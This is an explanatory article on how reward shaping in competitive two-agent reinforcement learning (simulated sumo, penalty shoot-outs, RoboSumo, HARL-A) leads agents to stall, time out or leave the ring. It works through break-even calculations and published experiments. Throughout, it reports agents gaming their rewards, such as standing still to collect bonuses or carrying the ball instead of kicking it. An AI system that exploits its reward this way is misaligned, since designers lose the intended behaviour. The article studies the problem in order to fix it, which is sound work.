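# Reward shaping in competitive two-agent reinforcement learning: how bonuses and penalties produce stalling, boundary violations and time-outs

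## The reward in a two-agent game and what shaping adds

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent receives a number, the reward, after each action and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more. When two agents compete, in a simulated wrestling match for example, the obvious choice is a reward at the end that depends on whether the agent wins, loses or runs out of time with no winner. Designers usually add smaller rewards along the way, such as a bonus for each moment an agent stays on its feet or a penalty for stepping out of the ring. This practice, called reward shaping, makes learning faster but also changes the total that training maximises. If the bonus for standing is large enough, an agent collects more by standing still until time runs out than by trying to win.

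Shaping faults of this kind are among the loopholes that agents find in their reward functions. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which collects 26 accounts of machine-learning systems that surprised their builders, describes agents trained by reinforcement learning as routinely finding such loopholes. Competition adds a complication that most such accounts lack, because the reward one agent gets for a behaviour depends on what the other agent does.

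### Policies, returns and games

An agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action from what it observes, usually by assigning a probability to each possible action. Training aims at a policy with a high return, which is the sum of all rewards over a game. Later rewards normally count for less, because a discount factor γ, a number just below 1, multiplies each reward once for every step it lies in the future. The return is then r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) set γ to 0.995 when they trained simulated ants and humanoids against each other in four contests, including sumo. At that setting, a win worth 1 counts for about 0.61 if it is 100 steps away and about 0.08 if it is 500 steps away.

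The standard model for a single agent is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each transition, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone. A Markov game extends this to several agents, which all act at each step. The shared state changes according to their joint action, and each agent has its own reward. Neither agent in a two-agent game controls the next state alone, since a shove in the ring moves an opponent who is off balance but does little to one who has braced for it.

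An agent can be trained as if its opponent were part of the environment as long as the opponent's policy stays fixed, because the agent then faces an ordinary Markov decision process (Garrido-Merchán, 2026, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*). Once the opponent also learns, this no longer holds, because the same action in the same state leads to different results at different points in training.

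A two-agent game is zero-sum if the agents' rewards always add up to zero, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. A pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium if neither agent can raise its return by changing only its own policy. Equilibrium play can look dull. For example, two wrestlers who circle each other until time runs out are at a Nash equilibrium if attacking would lower the return of whichever one tried it.

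Most of these systems learn by self-play, in which an agent trains against current or earlier copies of itself or of its training partner. According to OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play*, a plain-language account of the same experiments, self-play is attractive because the opponent always has about the right level of skill, improving as the agent does. However, when Bansal and colleagues always used the opponent's latest version, one agent pulled ahead early and the other never recovered, so they drew opponents at random from older versions instead.

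### Why designers add to the outcome reward

The outcome reward is given at the end of a game, and in principle a competitive agent needs no other reward. At the start of training, however, it may not be enough. Bansal and colleagues used a policy-gradient method, which compares the return that followed each action with the agent's learned estimate of that return, then makes actions that did better than estimated more probable. If every game ends the same way, every return matches the estimate, and the method has no basis for favouring one action over another.

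Untrained agents produce this monotony. The simulated humanoid has 17 joints to control, and if it moves them at random it cannot stand, let alone wrestle. In the same study's penalty shoot-out, the kicker earns a positive reward only if it reaches the ball and sends it past a defender and over the goal line. Bansal and colleagues call the probability of winning by random actions "minuscule" in most of their games. They therefore rewarded the agents at every step for basic actions such as standing up and moving forward, and reduced those rewards to zero as training went on.

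The word "shaping" comes from psychology. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, a set of university lecture slides, gives the example of teaching a dog to fetch slippers. The trainer first rewards the dog for entering the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally only for bringing them. Parr doubts that constantly adjusting rewards in this way is practical with an algorithm. If nobody adjusts the rewards, the dog is still rewarded for entering the closet long after it has learned to go there.

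Designers reward the means as well as the end because frequent small rewards produce useful behaviour sooner than a rare large one, but an agent trained on the sum cannot tell which part was only a means (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*). The best-known example comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which an agent had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. According to Marklund and colleagues, the agent earned reward for moving closer to the goal, and it rode in circles without finishing. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced well-known "bugs" of shaping to bonuses that lack a particular mathematical form, called potential-based.

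### A ring game

A simplified version of sumo illustrates how outcome and shaping rewards interact. Two agents stand in a round ring, and each tries to push the other out or knock it down. The winner receives W and the loser receives L. If neither has won after T steps, the game ends in a time-out and each agent receives D. W, L and D make up the outcome reward. Shaping adds a per-step bonus b while an agent is upright and a region penalty c, a negative number, for every step it spends outside the permitted area or too close to its edge.

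If the game ends after τ steps, where τ is at most T, an agent's return is

Σ γᵗ(b·uₜ + c·oₜ) + γ^τ·Z,

with the sum running from t = 0 to τ − 1. Here uₜ is 1 while the agent is upright and 0 otherwise, oₜ is 1 while it is in the penalised region and 0 otherwise, and Z is whichever of W, L and D the game produced. Only the last term has anything to do with winning. The bonus and the penalty accumulate for as long as the game lasts.

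Consider first the game without shaping and without discounting, so that b = c = 0 and γ = 1. An agent has two options. It can attack, which settles the game one way or the other, with probability p of a win and 1 − p of a loss. Or it can stall, which means keeping its distance until the clock runs out. Attacking is worth pW + (1 − p)L on average, and stalling is worth D. Attacking is therefore the better choice when

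pW + (1 − p)L > D,

and moving L to the other side gives p(W − L) > D − L, or

p > p\* = (D − L)/(W − L).

The threshold p\* is the probability of a successful attack at which attacking and stalling give the same expected reward. It equals the difference in reward between a time-out and a loss, divided by the difference between a win and a loss. With the common choice W = 1, D = 0 and L = −1, p\* = (0 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.5. An agent whose attacks succeed 60 per cent of the time averages 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per game by attacking and 0 by stalling. At 40 per cent, attacking averages −0.2 per game, so stalling is better.

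Multiplying all three payments by 1000 leaves p\* where it was, and so does adding the same amount to each of them. What counts is where D lies between L and W. In the sumo of Bansal and colleagues a draw cost both agents 1000, the same as a loss, which puts D at L and brings the break-even probability down to zero: any chance of winning, however small, justifies an attack. (Their game is then no longer zero-sum, because a draw takes 1000 from each side.)

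The formula assumes that a stalling agent can always survive until the time limit, but against a determined attacker it often cannot. If it loses with probability q before then, stalling is worth qL + (1 − q)D, and the threshold falls to (1 − q)p\*. With q = 0.2 in the example, attacking is better than stalling when its success rate exceeds 40 per cent. A smaller ring or a higher step limit would probably raise q, so arena size and the step limit affect the decision even though neither appears in p\*.

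### Three reasons why an agent stalls

A stalling agent looks much the same on video whatever the cause. It backs away, circles, or stands still until time runs out. The cause may lie in the rules of the game, the shaping reward, or the training, and a remedy that works for one can be useless or harmful for the others.

The rules of a game can cause stalling even without shaping. Suppose that in the unshaped ring game with p\* = 0.5, the defender has an advantage, so that whoever attacks wins only 40 per cent of the time. Then neither agent should attack. Mutual stalling is a Nash equilibrium, and two perfectly trained agents will let every game time out. If one agent is more skilled, the stronger one attacks and the weaker one runs, because a time-out is the best result it can get. Longer training only makes the stalling more reliable. A designer who wants livelier games has to change the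 game itself, by lowering D or redrawing the ring. But if the rewards represent a real contest in which a draw has value, the agent has found good play, and the designer should leave the game unchanged.

A shaping reward can make stalling the best policy in a game whose rules give no reason for it. Let b = 0.01 and T = 500, with the other rewards as before and no discounting. An agent that stays upright until time runs out collects 5. An agent that attacks and is certain to win at step 100 collects only 2, made up of 1 in bonuses and 1 for the win. A better fighter that wins sooner collects even less, because the bonuses stop when the game ends.

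Marklund and colleagues analyse a small model with the same structure. It has three states: a waiting state with a reward of 0, a stepping stone with a reward of −1 per visit, and a goal with a large reward M. The agent can reach the goal only through the stepping stone, and after reaching it must return to the waiting state for a long time. If the designer credits the stepping stone with as little as a twentieth of M, and the wait is long enough, the agent that maximises this reward eventually stays on the stepping stone permanently. Its true reward is then −1 at every step, the worst possible average. This happens when the agent cannot reach the valuable state often but can repeat the helpful one at will. The theorem covers only the three-state model, in which a single agent acts forever, but a wrestling match meets both conditions, since an agent can stand upright at every step and can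 win only once. The designer can fix the problem by shrinking, redesigning or withdrawing the bonus, without changing the rules.

An agent may also keep stalling when neither the rules nor the shaping makes stalling the best policy, because it has failed to learn anything better. An attack requires several skills in sequence, and an agent that has learned only some of them may do worse by attacking than by stalling. Suppose a fully trained charge would win 70 per cent of the time in the unshaped game, for an average reward of 0.4, while the agent's current clumsy charge wins 10 per cent of the time and averages −0.8, and stalling earns 0. A learner that improves its policy in small steps will abandon the charge long before it becomes good, and will stay at a local optimum, a policy that is better than similar policies but worse than a very different one.

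Bansal and colleagues report that agents trained singly occasionally got stuck in this way. Groups of three policies trained against one another were more robust to it, and the best humanoid from such a group clearly beat the best one trained alone, although group training made little difference for the ant. The choice of training opponents also had a large effect. In a comparison of four training schemes with identical rewards, humanoid wrestlers that met only the latest version of their opponent won 25 per cent of their games, while those whose opponents came from the more recent half of the training history won 63 per cent.

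Shaping faults and failures to learn can overlap, because a shaping reward can itself stop an agent from learning to reach its goal, even where reaching it would still earn the most. Trott, Zheng and colleagues observe in *Keeping Your Distance* that simply rewarding an agent for being nearer to its goal often fails because it leaves learning vulnerable to local optima. The useful test is whether stalling would remain the best policy for an agent with unlimited training. If so, the reward needs changing. Otherwise, the learner needs more practice, more varied opponents, an easier starting position, or a better-chosen bonus.

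That last item is why a wrong diagnosis can do harm. Cutting the bonus is the right response when it rewards stalling, but may be the worst response when the agent stalls because it can barely walk. Bansal and colleagues found early rewards for standing and moving crucial, because without them the agents could not reach the outcome reward at all. Yet sumo agents that kept those rewards throughout training learned only to stand and move towards the centre of the ring, even though the game penalised a draw as heavily as a loss.

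In principle, the break-even probability distinguishes the cases. One can compute it first for the outcome reward alone, then with the shaping rewards included, and compare an attack's probability of winning with each threshold. An attack that would win 60 per cent of the time exceeds the unshaped threshold of 0.5, so if an agent declines it, the rules are not the cause of the stalling. The probability of winning is hard to estimate, however, because it must be that of a competent attack, and the games of an agent that has always stalled contain none.

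## Per-step bonuses and why standing still can pay

A per-step bonus for standing upright stops when the game ends, so an agent that has learned not to fall can collect more of it only by making the game last longer. If games never ended, the bonus would not encourage stalling, because every agent that kept its balance would collect the same total whatever else it did.

### A bonus made for walking

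The standing bonus comes from single-agent tasks in which a simulated robot learns to walk, and designers still use it there. *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for learning locomotion from human motion, gives a constant "survival" reward at every step, partly to encourage longer episodes and partly to keep the total reward positive. The total can turn negative because walking rewards also include penalties, for example for driving the joints hard. If the penalties in an average step outweigh the rewards, an agent may get its highest return by falling over at once, which ends the episode and stops the penalties. A bonus large enough to prevent this can make the agent stand still instead.

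*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) describes how a per-step bonus rewards standing still in Humanoid-v1, a standard test in which a humanoid model has to learn to walk. The humanoid receives a bonus of 5 for each time step in which it has not fallen. If it stands still for 1000 time steps, it receives 5000, minus a small penalty for the effort of balancing. Other researchers had used returns of 2500 or 5280 as thresholds for success, so a humanoid that never walked would pass the lower threshold and come close to the higher one.

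The paper's learning method tries small random changes to the policy and moves towards those that raise the return. With the bonus in place, it found policies that stood still for the full thousand steps. According to the paper, an agent has to risk falling early to discover walking, and the bonus discourages policies that fall early. When the researchers subtracted the bonus during training, the method reached 6000 under the normal reward, more than an agent can earn just by standing. *Multitask Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning with Long and Short Episodes* (2022) reports the same standing behaviour and the same remedy on a later version of the humanoid task.

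Dropping the bonus does not always work. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) compared bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a simulated two-legged walker and found that 1 gave by far the best results. With no bonus, the walker fell forward and struggled to find even a basic gait. With a bonus of 5, it stood still. These results come from one body and one learning algorithm, so the numbers will not carry over to other tasks. But a bonus can be too small as well as too large, and a designer has no reason to expect that a value copied from another task will work.

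### What a sumo wrestler earned at each step

Bansal and colleagues copied theirs. They adapted the reward of Humanoid-v1 to their four contests and, by their own account, did not tune the weights. The walking reward has four parts: forward speed, a cost for the joint commands, a cost for impacts, and the standing bonus. For sumo they removed forward speed and subtracted the wrestler's distance from the centre of the ring. The shaping reward of a humanoid wrestler at each step was therefore

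C − 0.1‖a‖² − 5·10⁻⁷‖F‖² − √(x² + y²).

Here C is +5 if the centre of the body is at a height of at least 1.0 and −5 if it is lower. The list of joint commands is a, the list of contact forces on the body is F, and x and y give the wrestler's position relative to the centre of the arena. The original walking task gave a fallen humanoid nothing. Changing this to −5 made the gap between standing and lying down 10 per step.

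The bonus is by far the largest term. If all 17 joint commands had size 1, they would reduce the reward by 1.7 per step. The environment clips each contact force at 1, so each force can subtract at most half a millionth, and the impact penalty is negligible. A wrestler loses 1 for each unit of distance from the centre, so the distance penalty would cancel the bonus only at five units. A wrestler therefore gets the highest reward by standing in the middle of the ring and moving as little as it can.

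The formula doesn't include the opponent, so a humanoid alone in an empty ring would earn just as much from it. Removing forward speed also removed the only term that rewarded activity. A humanoid that stands still in sumo gives up only the outcome reward, whereas in the walking task it would give up the reward for speed.

The four-legged ant received a smaller bonus, +1 when its body was at a height of at least 0.28 and −1 when it was lower, and the penalty for joint commands was five times as large. Eight commands of size 0.5 are enough to cancel the bonus, so when the ant pushes hard, it loses more reward per step than it gains by standing.

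### Agents that kept the bonus

Bansal and colleagues normally phased out, or annealed, these rewards early in training. To test the effect of annealing, they trained a second set of agents on the sum of the shaping and outcome rewards throughout. They then matched the two sets against each other at intervals during training, in sumo and in the penalty shoot-out, and averaged the win rates over 800 games. In the shoot-out, they tested the annealed agent both as kicker and as defender.

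The annealed agents won in both games, but it is less clear by how much, because Bansal and colleagues plot the win rates as curves and describe the difference only as "a margin". The agents that kept the shaping also needed more training data.

The sumo wrestlers learned only to stand and move to the centre, the two behaviours that earned their shaping reward. The defender in the shoot-out learned to stand up but not to defend. Its shaping reward combined the usual penalties, a reward for the ball's distance from the goal, and a standing bonus that it received only in front of the goal. It received this bonus whether or not a shot went past.

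The kicker carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it, and a defender trained with annealing stopped it easily. The kicker's shaping reward was the full walking reward, including forward speed and the standing bonus, minus its distance from the ball and the ball's distance from the goal line. Suppose the kicker, the ball and the goal lie on a straight line. A kick that sends the ball five units ahead brings it five units closer to the goal but puts it five units further from the kicker, so the sum of the two distances stays the same. That sum falls only when the kicker itself moves forward. A straight kick therefore adds nothing to the shaping reward and a crooked one reduces it, while running forward with the ball is rewarded at every step. This explanation is an inference from the formula, and Bansal and colleagues did not test it.

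The experiment is good evidence that keeping the whole shaping reward did harm, since the agents otherwise trained in the same games. It cannot show how much of the harm came from the standing bonus, because the researchers kept or withdrew all the terms together. The standing wrestlers might have behaved differently with only the bonus or only the distance term.

The same study also rewards balance without rewarding time. In a contest where one humanoid must stop another from reaching a goal, the blocker receives a single reward of 1000 if it succeeds and is standing at the end, and nothing if it succeeds but has fallen. A longer game does not increase this reward. In the shoot-out, a successful defender likewise received an extra 500 if it was still standing at the end. This did not solve the problem for the defender that kept its per-step bonus, perhaps because it had to defend successfully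 before receiving the extra reward.

### How much standing is worth

A short calculation shows that a bonus of 5 could compete with a win worth 1000. The figures below are an illustration, not results from the paper. They use the discount factor of Bansal and colleagues, γ = 0.995, and their rewards of +1000 for a win and −1000 for a loss or a draw. The calculation leaves out all shaping terms except the bonus and assumes that a wrestler that stalls survives until the time-out.

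The illustration also assumes a limit of 500 steps per match. Bansal and colleagues give that limit only for a separate test, in which wind pushes a sumo-trained humanoid that has no opponent. The figure is plausible for matches too, because *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues, 2017) uses 500 steps for matches in its sumo environment, RoboSumo.

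A wrestler that stood forever would collect 5 + 5γ + 5γ² + …, which adds up to 5/(1 − 0.995) = 1000. That is as much as a win. If the game ends after τ steps, the wrestler collects only the part 1000(1 − γ^τ) of this sum, and then receives the payment Z for the outcome. Its return is

1000(1 − γ^τ) + γ^τ·Z = 1000 + γ^τ(Z − 1000).

The right-hand side shows that when the game ends, the wrestler gives up future bonuses worth 1000 and receives Z instead. For a win, Z is also 1000, so a win at step 10 and one at step 490 both return 1000, and the reward gives no incentive to win quickly. For a loss or a draw, the return is 1000 − 2000γ^τ, which increases the longer the wrestler delays the end. A loss at step 50 returns about −557, and a time-out at step 500 returns about 837.

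An attack that settles the game at step 50 with probability p of winning is therefore better than stalling when

1000p − 557(1 − p) > 837,

that is, when p is above about 0.90. Without the bonus, a win at step 50 is worth 778, a loss −778 and a time-out −82, and the attack needs a success rate of only about 45 per cent. The bonus doubles the break-even probability.

Without discounting, that 45 per cent would be zero, because a draw carries the same penalty as a loss. At γ = 0.995, however, a penalty of 1000 that is 500 steps away is discounted to 82, so a wrestler can avoid most of the penalty's effect by postponing it. The next table gives the break-even probability for an attack decided at step 50, with and without discounting.

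| Bonus per step | γ = 0.995 | No discounting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 0% |
| 1 (ant) | 54% | 23% |
| 5 (humanoid) | 90% | Stalling beats a certain win |

Discounting makes stalling more attractive when there is no bonus, because it shrinks the penalty for a draw. When the bonus is large, discounting makes stalling less attractive because it also shrinks future bonuses. The ant's smaller bonus moves the threshold by only nine percentage points, so under these assumptions the ant had much less incentive than the humanoid to stand still.

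The success rate an attack needs to break even depends heavily on the step limit. For the humanoid, it is 1 − γⁿ, where n is the number of steps between the end of the attack and the time-out. An attack decided at step 50 would need a success rate of 53 per cent if matches lasted 200 steps, and 99 per cent if they lasted 1000. The discount factor matters too. At γ = 0.999, the endless bonus is worth 5000, five times the value of a win, and a 500-step stall returns about 1360, compared with about 1200 for a certain win at step 50. A designer can check for this problem before training by comparing b/(1 − γ) with W. If b/(1 − γ) is greater, the agent loses more in future bonuses by winning than it gains from the win, so it does best to delay winning.

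In self-play the 90 per cent threshold is hard to reach because the opponent is about as good as the agent. An early attack that succeeds half the time returns 222 on average, while stalling returns 837. So far, these figures are consistent with what Bansal and colleagues saw.

But it does not explain everything Bansal and colleagues saw. A wrestler can also stand still until the last moment and then charge. With an even chance of success, that returns about 918, which is better than stalling to the end, because a failed charge leaves the wrestler no worse off than a draw. The sumo agents could have learned to do this, since they observed the time remaining. Ten steps before the time-out, turning a draw into a win would have improved the return from that point by about 1900, far more than any bonus they could still collect. Yet Bansal and colleagues mention no late charges among the agents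 that kept their shaping.

A likely explanation is that both the reward and the learning failed. The bonus made attacking early less rewarding than standing still, so the agents rarely practised attacking and could not do it well in the last ten steps. Nobody has tested this. One test would be to continue training the standing wrestlers with the same reward, but start them close to the time-out. If they learned to charge, lack of practice had stopped them from attacking late in the match.

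### Rewards for approaching and hitting

RoboSumo pays for more combative behaviour. Al-Shedivat and colleagues built it to study how agents adapt to a changing opponent, and its wrestlers are robots with four, six or eight legs. A win pays 2000 and a loss −2000. The appendix lists four shaping terms, with no bonus for standing among them:

- a penalty at each step proportional to exp(−d), where d is the opponent's distance from the centre of the ring;
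- a reward proportional to the agent's speed in the direction of the opponent;
- a reward proportional to the square of the total force on the opponent's torso;
- a penalty on the joint commands, against jittery movement.

The main text also lists a reward for staying close to the centre, which the appendix omits. The paper does not give the weights, so we cannot do a break-even calculation like the one for the humanoid. We can still consider which of these terms an agent could collect without winning.

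An agent can earn every per-step bonus without winning, though some require much more activity than others. The reward for staying near the centre requires the least, since an agent earns it by standing there, which also keeps the control penalty low. These two terms could produce the behaviour that Bansal and colleagues observed in their own sumo environment.

The penalty for the opponent's position falls steeply as the opponent moves away from the centre. The value of exp(−d) is 1 at the centre, 0.37 one unit away and 0.05 three units away. An agent that has driven its opponent three units out has therefore removed 95 per cent of the penalty, and it gains almost nothing more from this term by pushing the opponent the rest of the way to the edge. However, the term is never positive, so it gives the agent no reason to prolong the game, as a standing bonus does.

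A bonus for speed towards the opponent rewards pursuit even if the agent never reaches the opponent. If the opponent retreats at the same speed, the agent can collect the bonus at every step without getting any closer. It is unclear from the description whether moving away counts as negative speed or as zero. If it counts as negative, charging at a stationary opponent and backing off roughly cancel out. If it counts as zero, the agent could rock back and forth and collect the bonus on every forward movement.

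The force term is the closest to real wrestling, but an agent can collect it by hitting or leaning on the opponent for as long as the opponent stays in the ring. Because the force is squared, a shove that is twice as hard earns four times as much, which favours a few violent impacts over steady pressure. If one of those impacts wins the match, the agent can earn nothing more from hitting. The term also does not subtract the force on the agent itself. *RoboStriker* (2026), a system for humanoid boxing, rewards the contact force on the opponent's torso minus the force on the boxer's own. Two boxers leaning chest to chest would therefore earn about nothing from this term, whereas two RoboSumo wrestlers in the same position would both be rewarded.

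These effects are inferred from the formulas. Al-Shedivat and colleagues did not train wrestlers without the shaping terms for comparison, and they do not report that their agents leaned, rocked or chased instead of trying to win. The shaping may have been harmless, especially if its weights were small compared with the reward of 2000 for a win. It remained available at test time, when the agents could still use it to update their policies. *CompetEvo* (2024), which trains competing robots while their bodies evolve, borrows the design and rewards wrestlers for pushing the opponent outwards, staying at the centre and moving towards the opponent.

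Game results alone are a poor way to tell whether such terms have made wrestlers passive. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained agents in several contests, including a sumo game for ants in which a fall counts as a loss. They tested each final policy against earlier versions of itself, playing 1000 games per pairing in each of three training runs. Against more recent versions, the final policy won less and drew more. They take this as a sign that the policies had become more competitive. That is reasonable, because two strong wrestlers may be unable to move each other, but two wrestlers that had learned to keep their distance would also draw more often.

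## What a time-out pays

Two wrestlers that keep apart until the clock runs out each receive D, the reward for a time-out. Some designers treat a time-out as neutral, while others penalize both agents for it, sometimes as heavily as for a defeat. *CompetEvo* penalizes draws to encourage confrontation, arguing that without the penalty agents "might not learn aggressive behaviors". The paper does not test this claim, since it does not compare its wrestlers with others that could draw without a penalty.

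### Published payments

Two other reward schemes are useful for comparison. The first comes from *A Framework for Scalable Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in IsaacLab* (Peterson, Allred and colleagues, 2025), which presents HARL-A, a system in which teams of different robots compete in a physics simulator. One of its games is sumo between teams of four-legged Anymal robots and wheeled Leatherback rovers. The second is a convention from the makers of the Unity game engine, whose toolkit many hobbyists and researchers use to train game agents. Unity's *Training with Self-Play* assumes a final reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

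The last column of the table gives p\* = (D − L)/(W − L) for an attack in the last moment of a game, when discounting and further bonuses no longer matter.

| Game | Win | Loss | Time-out | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run-to-goal (Bansal and colleagues) | +1000 | −1000 | −1000 | 0% |
| Sumo (Bansal and colleagues) | +1000 | −1000 | −1000 | 0% |
| You-shall-not-pass, runner (Bansal and colleagues) | +1000 | −1000 | −1000 | 0% |
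| You-shall-not-pass, blocker (Bansal and colleagues) | By time-out only | −1000 | +1000 if standing, 0 if fallen | Does not apply |
| RoboSumo (Al-Shedivat and colleagues) | +2000 | −2000 | −1000 | 25% |
| Sumo (*CompetEvo*) | +2000 | −2000 | −1000 | 25% |
| HARL-A sumo, by its formula (Peterson and colleagues) | +κ | −κ | −κ | 0% |
| Self-play convention (Unity) | +1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |

A wrestler whose final charge would succeed one time in three should charge in every sumo game in the table, but under the Unity convention it should wait for the draw.

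Unity's toolkit tracks progress with an Elo rating, which estimates relative skill from wins, losses and draws, and determines the result of each game from the final reward. According to another version of the guide, Unity's *Training Self Play*, any final reward above 0 counts as a win and any below 0 as a loss. If a designer penalised draws, the toolkit would therefore record them as losses. It would do the same for a draw with only a small time penalty on its last step.

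A draw penalty also cannot make agents fight if they can win without fighting. In *CompetEvo*'s run-to-goal, two robots start face to face and each tries to reach a line behind the other. Without a warm-up phase that taught them to move close to the ground, the eight-legged spider robots could learn to jump over their opponent, which was a good way to earn the outcome reward for reaching the line. The researchers considered this undesirable because ordinary players could not do it and because it could make strategies diverge too early.

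### Draw penalties work mostly at the end

The break-even probabilities in the table differ by up to 50 percentage points, but only at the last moment of the game. Earlier, discounting shrinks the distant draw penalty, and the differences between the conventions almost disappear. The next table compares attacking immediately with stalling until time runs out. It uses γ = 0.995, the discount factor in both Bansal's sumo and RoboSumo, and leaves out all shaping rewards.

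| Steps left after the attack | Bansal's sumo | RoboSumo | Unity convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 45% | 47% | 50% |
| 200 | 32% | 41% | 50% |
| 100 | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| 50 | 11% | 31% | 50% |
| 0 | 0% | 25% | 50% |

A draw penalty encourages early attacks even less than these figures suggest, because a wrestler can also stall first and attack later. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p at any step. With W = 1 and L = −1, an immediate attack is worth 2p − 1, and an attack n steps later is worth γⁿ(2p − 1). If p is below 0.5, both values are negative and the later attack has the smaller expected loss. A wrestler that expects to lose more often than it wins should therefore wait as long as it safely can, whatever the draw penalty. The penalty affects what it does at the end, when it has to choose between attacking and accepting the draw.

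If this is right, a heavy draw penalty should produce long circling followed by a burst of attacks, at least for wrestlers that can observe the time remaining and survive that long. A researcher could check this by recording how many steps remain when each attack begins. A designer who wants action throughout the match probably needs something else, such as a smaller ring or a shorter time limit.

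### A formula that ranks leaving together above a time-out

In HARL-A's sumo, team i receives

R = τ · (Lⱼ − Lᵢ − φ) · κ.

Here Lᵢ is 1 if any robot on team i leaves the ring at that moment and 0 otherwise, and Lⱼ is the same for the opposing team. Both are indicators, unlike the L used so far. The time-out indicator φ is 1 if the game reaches its maximum length. The tie indicator τ is 0 if both teams leave at the same moment and 1 otherwise, and κ scales the whole reward.

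If only the opponent leaves, the bracket is 1 − 0 − 0 and the team receives κ. If only the team leaves, it receives −κ. In a time-out, neither team has left and φ is 1, so both receive −κ, the same as for a loss. If both leave together, τ makes the reward 0.

The formula gives a reward of 0 for ties but not for time-outs, although Peterson and colleagues write that it gives no reward for either. If a time-out were worth 0, the break-even probability would be 50 per cent instead of 0.

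Under the printed formula, both teams would do better to leave the ring together than to let time run out. A planned joint exit is unlikely, however, because either team could stop just before stepping over the edge and receive κ instead of 0, while the other loses. Leaving together is therefore not a Nash equilibrium.

More realistically, a team that is about to lose can use the rule by dragging an opponent over the edge as it goes out itself, so that it receives 0 instead of −κ. Just before a time-out, a team can gain as much by tackling an opponent so that both fall out. When each team has two robots, only one from each side has to fall out, because a team is out as soon as any member leaves.

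All of this is inferred from the formula, and the behaviour that Peterson and colleagues report neither confirms nor refutes it. Rovers learned to unbalance an Anymal by pulling at its leg, and Anymals learned to drag rovers out of the arena. A robot that drags its opponent is often close to the edge itself, but Peterson and colleagues present dragging as a way to win, not to escape defeat.

The paper mainly measures how often trained teams beat their own untrained versions, over 1000 simulated matches at a time. Untrained robots are easy to push out, so this measure would not reveal a habit of timing out against equally good opponents. It therefore helps to report time-outs separately, as Soatto does for agents in a 20-turn wargame in *MiniHedgemony Asymmetric Reward Structures in Self Play Wargames*.

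### When one side wins by time-out

In many contests, one side wins when time runs out. An evader wins by staying free until then, and a hider wins by remaining unseen. For these agents D equals W, so the break-even probability is (W − L)/(W − L) = 1. An attack that is certain to succeed is only as good as stalling, and any other attack is worse. Stalling is therefore correct play, so a penalty for it would train the agent to play badly.

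The blocker in You-shall-not-pass wins by keeping the runner from the goal until time runs out. The runner receives −1000 for a time-out, the same as for any other failure, so it should try anything that might succeed. This keeps the game active even though the blocker benefits from a time-out. Bansal and colleagues saw the blocker learn to raise its hand to stop the runner, and the runner eventually learn to duck under it.

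A fallen blocker receives nothing, so falling can be better than letting the runner pass. Suppose the blocker can dive and stop the runner for certain, but won't get up again. The dive earns 0. Staying upright earns 1000 if the block succeeds and −1000 if it fails, so if it succeeds with probability q, the expected reward is 2000q − 1000. This is negative when q is below 0.5, and only then should the blocker dive. A designer who wants fewer dives could penalize falling, but with a penalty of 1000, the blocker would never have a reason to dive, even as a last resort.

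The blocker's shaping reward was also less likely to encourage the wrong behaviour than the sumo wrestlers' was. At each step it combined the standing bonus and the usual penalties for effort and impacts with a reward for the runner's distance from the goal. The bonus and the distance reward both add up over time, so they favour a long game, which is also how the blocker wins. The same standing bonus that made sumo wrestlers passive is therefore roughly in line with the blocker's objective.

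### Charging for every step

A designer can also discourage stalling by subtracting a small amount k from the reward at every step. Unlike a draw penalty, this step penalty applies from the start and makes an early win worth more than a late one. But it also makes a late defeat worse than an early one, and if k is too large, the agent gets the most reward by losing at once.

Suppose a game would last n more steps and then pay Z on average. Without discounting, playing on is worth Z − kn and losing immediately is worth L. A quick defeat is therefore better when

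kn > Z − L,

that is, when the remaining time cost is greater than what the agent gives up by losing. Take a 500-step game with the Unity payments and a time cost of 0.005. Playing to the end costs 2.5. An agent that loses at once receives about −1, one that holds out for a draw receives −2.5, and one that wins on the last step receives 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. The agent should run out of the ring straight away unless it can win much sooner. At a time cost of 0.001, the whole game costs 0.5, and a draw is better than an early loss.

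If the designer penalises a draw as heavily as a loss, Z − L in the inequality is 0 for an agent that expects to draw. Without discounting, any added time penalty then makes a quick defeat better than a time-out, so an agent whose estimated chance of winning is zero should leave the ring voluntarily.

Discounting reduces the danger that a time penalty will make the agent give up, because it gives the agent a reason to postpone a loss. If the agent will lose anyway, holding out is better than giving up as long as the penalty per step, k, is less than (1 − γ) times the size of the loss. At γ = 0.995 and a loss of 1000, as in Bansal's sumo, k would have to exceed 5 before giving up became attractive.

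In *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Oh, Rho and colleagues (2019) trained agents for duels in the online game *Blade & Soul*. Each duel lasts at most three minutes, or 1800 steps. The agents received 10 for a win and −10 for a loss. They also gained reward when their health minus the opponent's rose, and lost reward when it fell. The researchers created three fighting styles by varying the time penalty, the penalty for distance from the opponent, and the weight of the agent's own health relative to the opponent's.

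| | Aggressive | Balanced | Defensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time cost per step | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Distance penalty | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Weight of own to opponent's health | 5:5 | 5:5 | 6:4 |
| Average game length | 66.6 s | 91.7 s | 179.9 s |
| Wins against a baseline agent | 59.5% | 63.8% | 63.2% |
| Wins and losses against professionals | 11–1 | 5–7 | 5–5 |

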